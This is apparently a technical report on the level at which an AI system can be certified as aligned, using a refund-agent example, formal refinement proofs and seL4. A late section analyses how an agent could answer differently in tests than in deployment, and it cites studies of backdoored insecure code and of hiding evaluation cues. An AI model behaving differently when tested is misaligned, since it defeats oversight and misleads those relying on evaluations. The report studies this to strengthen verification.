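# At which level of abstraction should an AI system be certified as aligned?

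## Four levels at which an AI system can be certified

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Certification is an older engineering practice in which someone examines a product, such as an aircraft part or a piece of software, and vouches in writing that it meets a stated requirement. The first difficulty in certifying an AI system as aligned is deciding what counts as the system. One company trains a neural network, a second writes software that lets the network send emails and move money, and a third uses the result with its staff and customers. A certificate could cover any of these products.

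*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes alignment as a relation in which some x is aligned with some y. Arguments about alignment are often about y, such as whose values or which instructions should count, but researchers also differ over x. Some take x to be behaviour that they can measure on a particular task, others AI products at work in realistic settings, and others the goal that a future superhuman system would pursue. For certification, the most important candidates for x are the weights, the model, the agent and the deployed system.

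### The refund agent, from the weights up

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a package arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and pays. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent never pays more than $500 on a claim without human approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples, and according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide lists large refunds as a high-risk decision that an agent should pass to a person.

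The lowest level is the weights, the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. The developer controls the weights unless it has published them, in which case anyone can download a copy and alter it. Because the network operates on numbers rather than on dollars or claims, someone has to translate the refund rule into arithmetic to state it at this level. The rule then says that for every string of input numbers that encodes a claim without an approval, the computation must not output numbers that encode a payment above $500. One could also state something about the network's inner workings, for instance that an identifiable part of it detects a missing approval and suppresses the payment.

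The model is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights define. Different weights can define the same model. If an engineer reorders the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, the stored numbers change but the mapping stays the same. A language model takes in text and produces text, and some of its output is a request to use a tool, such as a line asking for a payment function to run with the amount 600. At this level, the rule means that the model does not write a request for more than $500 when the input contains no record of approval. The developer controls the model too, though a shop can usually choose among versions and can sometimes train one further. In practice, the shop uses a served model, which is the mapping as a provider computes it on particular hardware at a particular numerical precision.

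The rule as stated for the model doesn't prevent separate requests on the same claim from adding up to more than the limit. The model may request $300 in the morning and another $300 in the afternoon, and neither request exceeds the limit. The model could take the first payment into account in the afternoon only if the surrounding software included it in the input, which depends on the software rather than the model.

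The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, memory, tools, and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" and "agent harness" interchangeably, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and distinguishes harness from scaffold more finely than the argument here needs. The shop's engineers, or a vendor they hire, control the scaffold. At this level, the rule is that the agent's payment commands on one claim never total more than $500 in any run, unless the scaffold holds a recorded approval. The engineers can enforce this with a few lines of code that keep a running total and block any payment that would break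 the rule.

An agent can issue a command to pay without the payment going through. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent may tell a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sample refund task therefore checks both that the agent called the refund tool with an amount of at most 100 and that the refund is recorded as processed.

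Outcomes are a property of the deployed system, which consists of the agent and its users, operators, procedures and environment. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) observes that a response that is harmless as advice may become consequential once it directly initiates a payment, and concludes that the model is no longer always the natural boundary of what is being engineered. At this level, the rule is that no customer receives more than $500 on a claim unless a person with the authority to do so has approved it. This rule can be broken even when the agent works as designed. The bank's software may time out and send the same payment twice, a tired clerk may approve everything in the queue, or a customer may file one broken television as two claims. No single party controls the whole system, since the shop sets the procedures, the bank runs the payments, and the customers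 make their own choices.

### What a certificate contains

In this report, a certificate has four parts: a stated property, the object said to have it, the assumptions the claim rests on, and the evidence or proof for it. For the refund agent, the property might be that payment commands on a claim never total more than $500 without an earlier entry in the approvals table. The object would be a particular version of the scaffold, and the evidence would be a proof about the payment code. The assumptions would be that the agent has no other route to the bank account and that only staff can write to the approvals table. If the agent can also write to that table, the proof is still valid, but the agent can approve its own payments of any amount. Gopinath states that a formal certificate establishes only the properties expressed in the specification, under its stated assumptions.

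Evidence varies in strength. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building formally checkable ethical properties into AI development, contrasts training with formal invariants. Training that strongly discourages a behaviour still leaves some probability that it occurs, whereas a formal invariant is a condition that the modelled system must never violate. If an agent breaks the refund rule on one claim in 100,000 and handles a million claims a year, it would break the rule about ten times a year on average, yet a test on a thousand claims would most likely find no violations. An invariant rules out all violations, but only within the model of the system used in the proof. If that model omits the bank's payment retries, the proof doesn't cover violations caused by them.

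Defining the property to be certified is a separate task from showing that a system has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, takes its terms for these tasks from systems engineering. Specification defines the desired behaviour precisely. Verification provides justifications or guarantees that the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of the people concerned.

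The refund rule is hard to specify precisely. Engineers must decide whether store credit counts as payment, whether a claim is one order, one item or one complaint, and whether an approval has to name an amount or a yes to $600 also covers $6,000. Suppose they settle on "no single payment exceeds $500 without approval" and prove that the agent complies. The agent can still pay three instalments of $400 without approval, and its certificate remains valid. Even a flawless proof can't reveal this error, because the error is in the specification. Anthropic's practical test for evaluation tasks also suits specifications. Two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether a given run passes.

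### Aligned, safe, and checkable

Neither "aligned" nor "safe" is a specification in this sense, and the two words mean different things. In a widely used definition from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned system can therefore still make mistakes. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing harm to people, property and the natural environment. Khlaaf treats alignment as one kind of system requirement and objects to counting it as a safety measure, because a system can do harm by doing exactly what its makers intended. In her example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car takes the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary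 if doing so would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

Alignment and harmlessness are also distinct in the shop example. An agent that earnestly tries to follow policy but misreads yen as dollars is aligned, even though it loses the shop a great deal of money. An agent that tries to enrich a confederate but is stopped by the payment code every time is misaligned, though harmless in this respect. An aligned agent will also reject honest claims if the shop's owner wants it to. Großmann (2026) concludes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a harmful outcome does not by itself establish that a system was misaligned, since aligned systems can cause harm by accident and misaligned ones may cause none.

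Certifying a system as "aligned" without further specification would also require deciding whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves that to context, and lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole. "Causes no harm" has no natural boundary in time or space. Any fully general method also faces a mathematical obstacle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) models an alignment property as a set of computable functions, the acceptable behaviours, and a universal verifier as an algorithm that decides for any program whether the function it computes is in the set. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, no such algorithm exists unless the set contains every computable function or none.

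That result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property, especially if the program was written with the proof in mind. Großmann, who is pessimistic about guarantees in open-ended conditions, grants that people can specify narrow targets explicitly, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. The $500 rule is a target of this kind because it mentions amounts and records, which a computer can compare. It is also far weaker than alignment or safety, since an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it. To exclude that agent, Gopinath would add a second bound to the specification, a set of behaviours that the system must be able to produce. Certifying a system "as aligned" is therefore best understood as certifying particular properties that an aligned system would have.

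### What each certificate has to cover

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, supply a notation that makes the differences between levels easy to see:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed behaviour, M the model, S the scaffold, and C the context: the users, the kind of task, and the human oversight. (They use M for the weights, but weights affect behaviour only through the mapping they define.) B is best read as the set of everything the system might do, because customers vary and language models usually pick their words partly at random. Each possible course of events is a trace, and B satisfies the refund rule when every trace obeys it.

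They argue from two imagined medical systems that run the same model, M. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, and someone who has examined only M cannot tell which one is in use. To draw conclusions about B from M, one must hold S and C fixed or show that they do not matter.

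A certificate can hold different letters fixed, and whatever it does not fix, it has to cover.

| Certificate | Fixed | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model, for general use | M | the property holds for every S and every C |
| Scaffold | S | the property holds for every M, in the contexts its assumptions allow |
| Deployed system | M, S and C, or a stated range of them | the property holds for that combination, or throughout that range |

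Read literally, "every S" includes a scaffold whose programmer confused dollars with cents, and another that ignores the model and pays $600 to anyone who asks. No model can stop the second scaffold from breaking the refund rule, so on this reading a general-use model certificate for a rule about payments is false for every model.

Its author could narrow the range of scaffolds. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies an assumption of this form behind current alignment training, that a model trained on good behaviour "also behaves desirably when equipped with relevant scaffolds". How much this assumption covers depends on which scaffolds count as relevant. Alternatively, the author could certify what the model writes instead of what the shop pays. A certificate about outputs can be true of a model on its own, but it protects the shop's money only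 when combined with an argument that the scaffold pays what the model requests and nothing else. An argument like this, which carries a property from one level to the next, is a transfer step. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) holds that once AI systems act in the world, nobody can certify alignment at the level of the model. This seems right for properties that concern effects in the world, but it is too strong a claim for properties of outputs.

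For the refund rule, the claim about "every M" may be easier to establish, even though it is broader and covers a model trained by a thief. If every payment has to pass through code that checks the running total against the approvals table, it makes no difference what the model writes. This works only for properties that such code can check, which excludes whether the customer deserved the refund.

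The certificate for a deployed system requires the least work from its author and goes out of date soonest. A certificate for one exact combination of M, S and C lapses when the developer updates the model or the shop rewrites a prompt. One that covers a stated range lasts longer. Khlaaf recommends borrowing a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the specific operating conditions under which a system is designed to behave properly. For the shop, these conditions might be claims in English, amounts in dollars, two named model versions and a staffed approval desk, so the certificate would not apply when nobody is at the desk.

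### Other ways of drawing the lines

Other authors divide the levels differently, and a reader comparing them can easily mistake a claim about one object for a claim about another. Vishwarupe and colleagues also have four levels, but theirs classify evidence. Model-level evidence concerns what training has induced, response-level evidence concerns outputs under fixed inputs, interaction-level evidence concerns conduct over many turns, and deployment-level evidence concerns a system inside a workflow with its policies and oversight. Their first two levels both concern M.

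*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds no consistent boundary between "model" and "system". A single 2024 memorandum from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators have adopted, uses "model" variously to mean a component of a system, a representation of something, and an input-output function. For present-day neural networks, the paper proposes that a model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system is one or more models with an interface to an environment and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, system prompts and databases that the model consults are not part of the model, but a small trained add-on that adjusts its parameters is, and agents are systems.

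Company documents aren't consistent about which level they describe, either. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer who reads such a card as a certificate of M may be relying on a filter that the buyer's own scaffold lacks.

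From here on, "weights" refers to what Sun and colleagues call a model, and "model" refers only to the input-output mapping, one of the OECD's several senses of the word. What Sun and colleagues call a "system" covers both the agent, which engineers can inspect as software, and the deployed system, which also includes people. Prompts, memory and filters belong to the scaffold, even when a filter is itself a trained network.

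## Refinement: how a proof about one description carries over to another

The strictest kind of transfer step comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. It relies on refinement, a relation between a detailed description of a system and a more abstract one. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) introduces the idea with a digital clock that displays hours and minutes. Covering the minutes turns it into an hour clock, so every sequence of hours it displays is one that an hour clock could display. A proof that hour clocks never jump from 3 to 5 therefore also applies to this clock, without any reasoning about minutes.

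### Traces and trace inclusion

Formally, a system can be described as a transition system, which has a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that lists the possible steps between them. If a state has several possible next states, the description leaves open which one follows. Part of each state is visible from outside and the rest is internal. For the refund agent, the visible part is a log of approvals and payments, and the internal part is everything else the scaffold stores. A trace is the finite sequence of visible parts that a run produces, with consecutive repeats removed, so an internal step such as a timer running out does not change the trace.

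Call the detailed system D and the abstract one A. D refines A when

Traces(D) ⊆ Traces(A)

which means that A allows everything D can visibly do. A safety property divides traces into good and bad ones. Suppose someone has proved that every trace of A is good, and take any trace of D. By refinement it is also a trace of A, so it is good. D therefore has the property, and the proof never looked inside D. Refinements also chain together: if E refines D and D refines A, then E refines A.

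The argument considers one finite trace at a time, so it does not cover hyperproperties, and it cannot guarantee that anything good ever happens.

The two descriptions also need a shared vocabulary. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study when a lower-level specification correctly implements a higher-level one. They give an example in which one specification sets a register's initial value to −3 and the other sets it to the bits 1111100. Those bits stand for −3 in one convention for negative numbers and −4 in another, so nobody can tell whether the specifications agree without knowing the convention. A log entry of 50000 from the refund agent is ambiguous in the same way, because it complies with the rule if the amount is in cents and breaks it if the amount is in dollars.

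### Matching one step at a time

Sets of traces are usually infinite, so nobody can compare them by going through a list. Forward simulation replaces the comparison with a check on single steps. One chooses a correspondence between states of D and states of A with the same visible part, and then shows two things:

1. Every initial state of D corresponds to an initial state of A.
2. Whenever d corresponds to a and D can step from d to d′, either A can step from a to some a′ that corresponds to d′, or a itself corresponds to d′.

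Every run of D then has a matching run of A. The two runs start in corresponding states, each step keeps them in corresponding states, and their visible parts agree throughout, so every trace of D is also a trace of A (trace inclusion).

If the correspondence is a function that computes A's state from D's, it is a refinement mapping. The conditions for safety involve only states and pairs of states, but Abadi and Lamport add a condition for liveness that involves whole runs. *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2020) proves a version of this result in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. This version requires matching steps only from states that D can reach. If D can reach a state, A can reach the corresponding one, so D cannot reach a bad state if A cannot reach the corresponding state.

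D may refine A even though no refinement mapping exists. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, A contains a clock that counts up for ever and displays only its last binary digit, while D alternates between 0 and 1. They look the same from outside, but no function can recover the clock's full value from D's single digit. A mapping can also fail because A makes a random choice earlier than D does, or because A takes more internal steps. If A's clock advances by one second per step and D's by ten, A needs 59 internal steps for each visible change of the minute, and D has too few steps to match them.

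Abadi and Lamport's remedy is to add variables to D that do not affect its visible behaviour. A history variable records the past, and a prophecy variable holds a guess about the future and can also add idle steps. They prove that, for safety properties, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible if two conditions hold. D's liveness requirements must not add extra safety requirements, and each finite visible history of A must correspond to only finitely many internal ones. However, Lamport and Merz (2020) concede in *Prophecy Made Simple* that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use, and they propose a simpler kind.

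### The refund agent pays twice

The abstract machine for one claim has a log and a single internal value, "approved", which starts as false. A manager's approval makes it true. The machine can pay more than $500 only when "approved" is true, and the payment sets it back to false. (Smaller payments would require a running total, which the example leaves out.)

The detailed machine is closer to what an engineer would write. An approval creates a token, a database record that permits one payment of a stated amount. To make a payment, the scaffold checks that a token exists, adds one to a count of attempts, and sends the command to the bank. When the bank confirms, the scaffold deletes the token. If no confirmation arrives within 30 seconds, the scaffold tries again, as networked software usually does.

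A manager issues a token for $800. The bank pays, but its reply never arrives. After 30 seconds, the scaffold finds the token still in the database and pays another $800.

To look for a refinement mapping, let "approved" be true when a token exists and the scaffold has made no attempt yet.

| What happens | Detailed state afterwards | "Approved" afterwards | Matching abstract step |
|---|---|---|---|
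| The manager approves $800 | token, 0 attempts | true | approve |
| The bank pays $800 | token, 1 attempt | false | pay |
| The reply is lost and the timer runs out | token, 1 attempt | false | no change |
| The scaffold retries and the bank pays $800 | token, 2 attempts | false | none |

The retry has no matching step because the abstract machine cannot pay while "approved" is false. If the mapping instead makes "approved" true whenever a token exists, the mismatch occurs at the first payment, which makes "approved" false in the abstract machine while the token is still in the database. No mapping can succeed, because only the detailed machine can produce the log "approval, $800, $800".

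The repair is to consume the token when the scaffold sends the command, not when the bank confirms it. "Approved" can then mean that a token exists. It becomes true when the token is issued and false when the command is sent, and a lost reply does not change it. The scaffold cannot retry without a token, so the proof does not need to match such a retry to a step in the abstract description.

In a real program, deleting the token and sending the command are separate operations, and the computer may crash between them. If the program deletes the token first, a crash leaves the customer unpaid until someone issues a new token. If it sends the command first, a crash can leave the token usable after the bank has paid. A model that treats both operations as one step omits this difference, so the engineers need a further refinement that splits them.

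Checking the remaining steps can expose errors that nobody suspected. If two managers each issue a token on the same claim, the detailed machine can make two payments, but the abstract machine can make only one, because setting "approved" to true a second time changes nothing. The engineers must either allow only one open token per claim or replace "approved" with a count. Similarly, Kammüller applied the formal definition to a design for handling medical data and found that an earlier, informal version contained subtle errors that made a secure refinement impossible.

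The abstract machine is a specification and can be wrong. If "approved" stayed true after a payment, the retry would have a matching step, the proof would succeed, and the shop would still pay $1,600 on an approval for $800.

### Over-approximation and testing

When D refines A, A is an over-approximation of D, meaning it allows everything D does and usually more. An "always" claim proved for A therefore holds for D, because if no trace of A breaks the rule, no trace of D can. But a trace of A that breaks the rule may be a false alarm, because D might be unable to produce it. An over-approximation can be very crude. For example, a scaffold certificate that holds for every model treats the model as a device that may output any text at any time.

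A set of test runs is an under-approximation, since it contains only some of the traces that the system can produce. A violation in a test is a real violation, but even if every test passes, the untested traces could still contain violations.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had already fuzz tested these libraries, which means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, explains that the project turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. There are more than 2 to the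 power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Proofs can also miss things when the model of the system leaves something out. Kammüller notes that attacks on systems with proven security often exploit such omissions.

Abstract interpretation is a systematic way to build over-approximations of programs. An analysis tool runs the program on descriptions of values, such as ranges, rather than the values themselves. Suppose the scaffold splits a $500 refund between the customer's card and store credit. The tool calculates that each part lies between $0 and $500, then adds the ranges to get a total between $0 and $1,000. This range is correct but too wide to confirm that the program stays within the limit, even though the program always pays exactly $500. A tool that also tracked the sum of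 the two parts could confirm it, but would need more computation.

### What simulation and bisimulation preserve

Some requirements concern what a system could still do, as well as what it does. "At every point, the customer can still get a refund" is true if every state the system reaches has a possible future that contains a refund, even if that future never happens. Branching-time logics such as CTL* express these requirements with the phrases "on every path from here" and "on some path from here".

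In a forward simulation, A can match every step of D, but D need not match every step of A. Claims that use only "every path" therefore carry from A down to D, and claims that use only "some path" carry from D up to A. The customer's requirement uses both and carries in neither direction. For example, a scaffold that never pays anyone is still a valid refinement of the abstract refund machine.

Bisimulation requires the same correspondence to match steps in both directions. It preserves every CTL* claim, including mixed ones, but it does not allow D to be stricter than A. With an $800 token, the repaired refund machine cannot pay $6,000, but the abstract machine allows that payment because its "approved" carries no amount. The machines are therefore not bisimilar, even though the detailed one is safer.

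These results assume that each step in one description matches exactly one step in the other. If a step may also match no change, claims about "the next step" do not carry over, and claims that something eventually happens carry over only if internal steps are guaranteed not to go on for ever. Branching time has one technical advantage. Manolios defines refinement through a simulation that permits steps matching no change, and proves that a refinement map then always exists, without the conditions that Abadi and Lamport needed.

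### When steps match only approximately

Exact matching suits payment code, but language models pick their words partly at random, and two versions of a model may differ slightly in the probabilities. Let A and D both take random steps through the same states. Suppose that after any history whatever, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ε between them. If A violates a safety property within n steps with probability p, then D does so with probability at most

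p + nε

The proof uses a series of hybrid systems. Hybrid k takes its first k steps with D's probabilities and the rest with A's, so hybrid 0 is A and hybrid n is D. Hybrids k − 1 and k differ only at step k, and by at most ε, so their chances of a violation also differ by at most ε. Adding up the n differences from hybrid 0 to hybrid n shows that the chances of a violation under A and D differ by at most nε.

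Over 10,000 steps, ε = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.01 to p. With ε = 10⁻⁴ it adds 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A more careful calculation replaces nε with 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.63 in this case and still too high to be much use to a shop. The risk is real, because an agent that makes a forbidden payment with probability 10⁻⁴ at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 10,000 steps. If the refund agent takes 20 steps per claim and handles 500 claims a day, it takes 10,000 steps daily, so even with ε = 10⁻⁶ the simple bound is uninformative after 100 days.

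The bound also requires the ε limit to hold after every possible history. An average of ε over ordinary conversations would not be enough, because a customer who finds one message to which D responds very differently can keep sending it.

### seL4: refinement from specification to binary

The best-known full-scale example of refinement is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with complete control over the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel cut to a minimum, so that even device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts seL4's size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system.

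The proof is a chain that runs from security properties to a specification of what the kernel does, then to the C code, and finally to the binary code that the processor runs. One security property is that a program running on seL4 cannot modify another program's data without authorisation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the link between specification and C code, functional correctness, as a proof that the code behaves as specified "and nothing more". Because the links compose, someone who wants to prove a further safety property of the kernel can usually work from the specification and ignore the code.

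If the chain of proofs stopped at the C code, we would still have to trust the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. The compiler might also interpret C differently from the proof, since the language's definition is ambiguous in places. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018), in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, set out to remove the need for this trust by verifying the compiler's output. They only had to prove that this binary matches its C source, not that the compiler is correct in general.

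Not every version of seL4 has every link. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but no security proofs for 64-bit x86 processors, and lists binary correctness only for one board with an older Arm processor. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced a binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V as well. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, reports that it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. Heiser adds that the verification covers only a single processor core. A certificate for "seL4" is therefore incomplete unless it names the configuration.

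The original functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep a verified component small.

Language models are changing how much effort these proofs take. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. Most of them show only that the code has no memory errors, a much weaker property than functional correctness. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its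 published specification.

Reducing the effort a proof takes does not shorten its list of assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware all work correctly. They also assume that devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof ignores timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The Foundation argues that an explicit list helps reviewers, because they can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

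The record of defects supports that argument. In more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) concentrated on validating assumptions and fixed a possible crash in cache handling on older Arm processors. The next major version again fixed problems outside the scope of the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of them.

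A shop could use seL4 to support one assumption in the refund agent's certificate. If the agent and the approvals table ran as separate components on a verified configuration, the integrity proof would guarantee that the agent could not write to the table, provided that whoever set up the system had not given it permission. For some configurations, the Foundation offers a verified program that reads a description of the permissions and sets up the system to match. A person still has to write that description, and any mistakes in it will carry over to the system.

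## Properties that refinement does not carry over

Refinement guarantees only that a detailed system does nothing its abstract description forbids. A scaffold that never pays anyone was therefore a valid refinement of the refund machine.

### Required behaviour as well as permitted behaviour

Gopinath's two bounds on a system fit in one line:

required behaviours ⊆ system behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours

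For the shop, the permitted behaviours are those in which no claim is paid more than $500 without approval. The required behaviours might include one in which a customer reports a broken $80 kettle, sends a photo and receives $80. An agent that refuses every claim satisfies the right-hand inclusion, because it never overpays, but fails the left-hand one, because it never refunds the kettle.

Ordinary refinement guarantees only the right-hand inclusion. It allows the detailed system D to drop any of A's traces, so even if A can produce every required behaviour, D may have lost some or all of them. The left-hand inclusion therefore has to be shown separately, with a run of D for each required behaviour. Tests suit this well, because a single successful run proves, for example, that the agent can pay for a kettle.

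Engineers can also build the requirement into the refinement relation. A modal specification separates the steps a system must offer from those it may offer. Under the relation in *On the specification of modal systems* (2024), an implementation can drop optional steps or make them compulsory, but must keep the compulsory ones. The shop could make paying small valid claims compulsory and leave store credit optional.

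Even with both bounds, the customer may never be paid. The left-hand inclusion requires only that a run with a payment exists, so an agent that pays or ignores each claim at random satisfies it. "Every claim eventually gets a decision" is a stronger requirement. It is a liveness property, so no finite log can show a violation, since the decision might still come later. A deadline makes the requirement easier to check, because "Every claim gets a decision within 48 hours" is a safety property if the log records the time.

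Forward simulation does not preserve liveness, since a scaffold that asks the bank for a status update every 30 seconds forever can match an abstract machine that takes no steps. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) fixes this by adding a progress condition to the simulation. Liveness also depends on the agent's surroundings responding, so *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) requires every operation that an agent delegates to an outside tool or another agent to end eventually, with either a result or a failure such as a timeout.

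### Requirements on a whole set of traces

Suppose the shop must give the same decision to any two people who send the same claim. The system breaks this rule if Anna receives $200 in one possible log and Boris sends the same claim but receives nothing in another. Anna's log does not break the rule by itself.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if the system's whole set of traces is one of the members. "The mean response time in each execution is under one second" is a trace property, whereas "The mean response time over all executions is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution is acceptable if the others are fast enough. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*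 (Finkbeiner, 2025), requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness all involve comparing executions.

Refinement can remove traces, so it preserves a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of a set of traces with the property also has it. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed. If A has a subset-closed property, D has it too, because D's traces are a subset of A's. If a property is not subset-closed, some set of traces T has it and a subset T′ lacks it. A system with the traces T′ then refines a system with the traces T but does not have the property.

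Every trace property is subset-closed, because removing traces from a set of good ones leaves only good ones. Observational determinism is also subset-closed. It requires that two traces that start in states an observer cannot tell apart continue to look the same to that observer. A violation is a pair of traces that start this way and then visibly diverge, and removing traces cannot create such a pair. Equal treatment has the same form, so it is subset-closed too.

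Clarkson and Schneider prove that a hyperproperty is subset-closed whenever a finite set of finite traces can expose every violation. If k traces are always enough, engineers can run k copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary safety property of the combination. For equal treatment, k is two, so engineers give both copies the same claim under different names and prove that the decisions never differ.

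A hyperproperty that requires certain traces to exist may not survive refinement. Generalised noninterference, a confidentiality requirement, says that for any traces t₁ and t₂, the system must also have a trace with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. An outsider who sees only the public events therefore cannot rule out any possible secret inputs. A refinement can break this property by removing the combined trace while keeping t₁ and t₂. Security researchers call such requirements possibilistic because they concern which combinations are possible.

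### An agent that answers differently when tested

The same failure can occur with tests. Suppose a claim arrives either in a test (t) or from a real customer after deployment (d). The specification permits two answers: A, decide the claim at once, and B, pass it to a person. The permitted traces are

tA, tB, dA, dB

The specification allows the same range of answers in tests and in deployment. An implementation whose only traces are tA and dB is a valid refinement, because both traces are on the list. This agent decides every claim in tests and passes every real claim to the shop's staff. A test report showing that it handles all claims unaided would be accurate, but the shop could learn nothing from it about how the agent behaves in deployment.

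This outcome does not require an unusual implementation. Any implementation that responds in both situations has three options in a test (only A, only B, or either) and the same three in deployment, which makes nine combinations. Only three of them allow the same responses in both situations.

The proof of the $500 rule still holds for the agent that behaves differently in deployment than in testing, because its behaviour can differ only where the specification leaves a choice open.

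One could instead require the same answer in both situations. Refinement would preserve that requirement because it is subset-closed, but the four-trace specification violates it by allowing both tA and dB. The engineers could narrow the specification to tA and dA, which would mean writing a rule that determines the answer for each claim. This is practical for payment code but much harder for a model that judges whether a photo shows a broken kettle, so the specification for such a model will probably have to leave choices open.

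*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows that forward simulation is equivalent to a stronger kind of refinement that preserves all hyperproperties. The implementation with only tA and dB has a forward simulation to the specification, but the theorem does not solve the problem because its framework requires the abstract system to satisfy the hyperproperty for every scheduler. A scheduler is a rule that resolves open choices and may take into account everything that has happened so far. The four-trace specification fails this requirement because a scheduler may pick A after t and B after d.

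It is therefore prudent to assume that an opponent will make every choice the specification leaves open. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) considers such an opponent, a malicious developer who exploits gaps in a specification to hide a trap and still delivers a machine-checked proof of compliance. In an AI model, the training process settles the open choices, and the developers may not know how it settled them.

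*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this dependence as a flow of information inside the model. The amount of information about the situation that can be extracted from the internal representations behind the model's decisions limits how far its behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. Santos-Grueiro trained two open-weight models to make this information harder to extract. The training reduced three kinds of deliberately constructed failure: agreeing with a user's false scientific beliefs, writing insecure code on a trigger, and leaking memorised data. However, the insecure-code behaviour disappeared even though simple classifiers could still detect the situation from the representations. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such failures harder to produce but does not guarantee their absence.

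In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a cue is any feature that correlates with evaluation, such as the structure of the prompts, even if it does not reliably identify a test. A model's answers may depend on the cue by accident of training or as part of a strategy, and the evaluation cannot distinguish the two. Researchers measure how often models suspect a test, as in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), but the requirement here is that the answers do not depend on the cue, whether or not the model suspects a test.

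### The refinement paradox and its remedies

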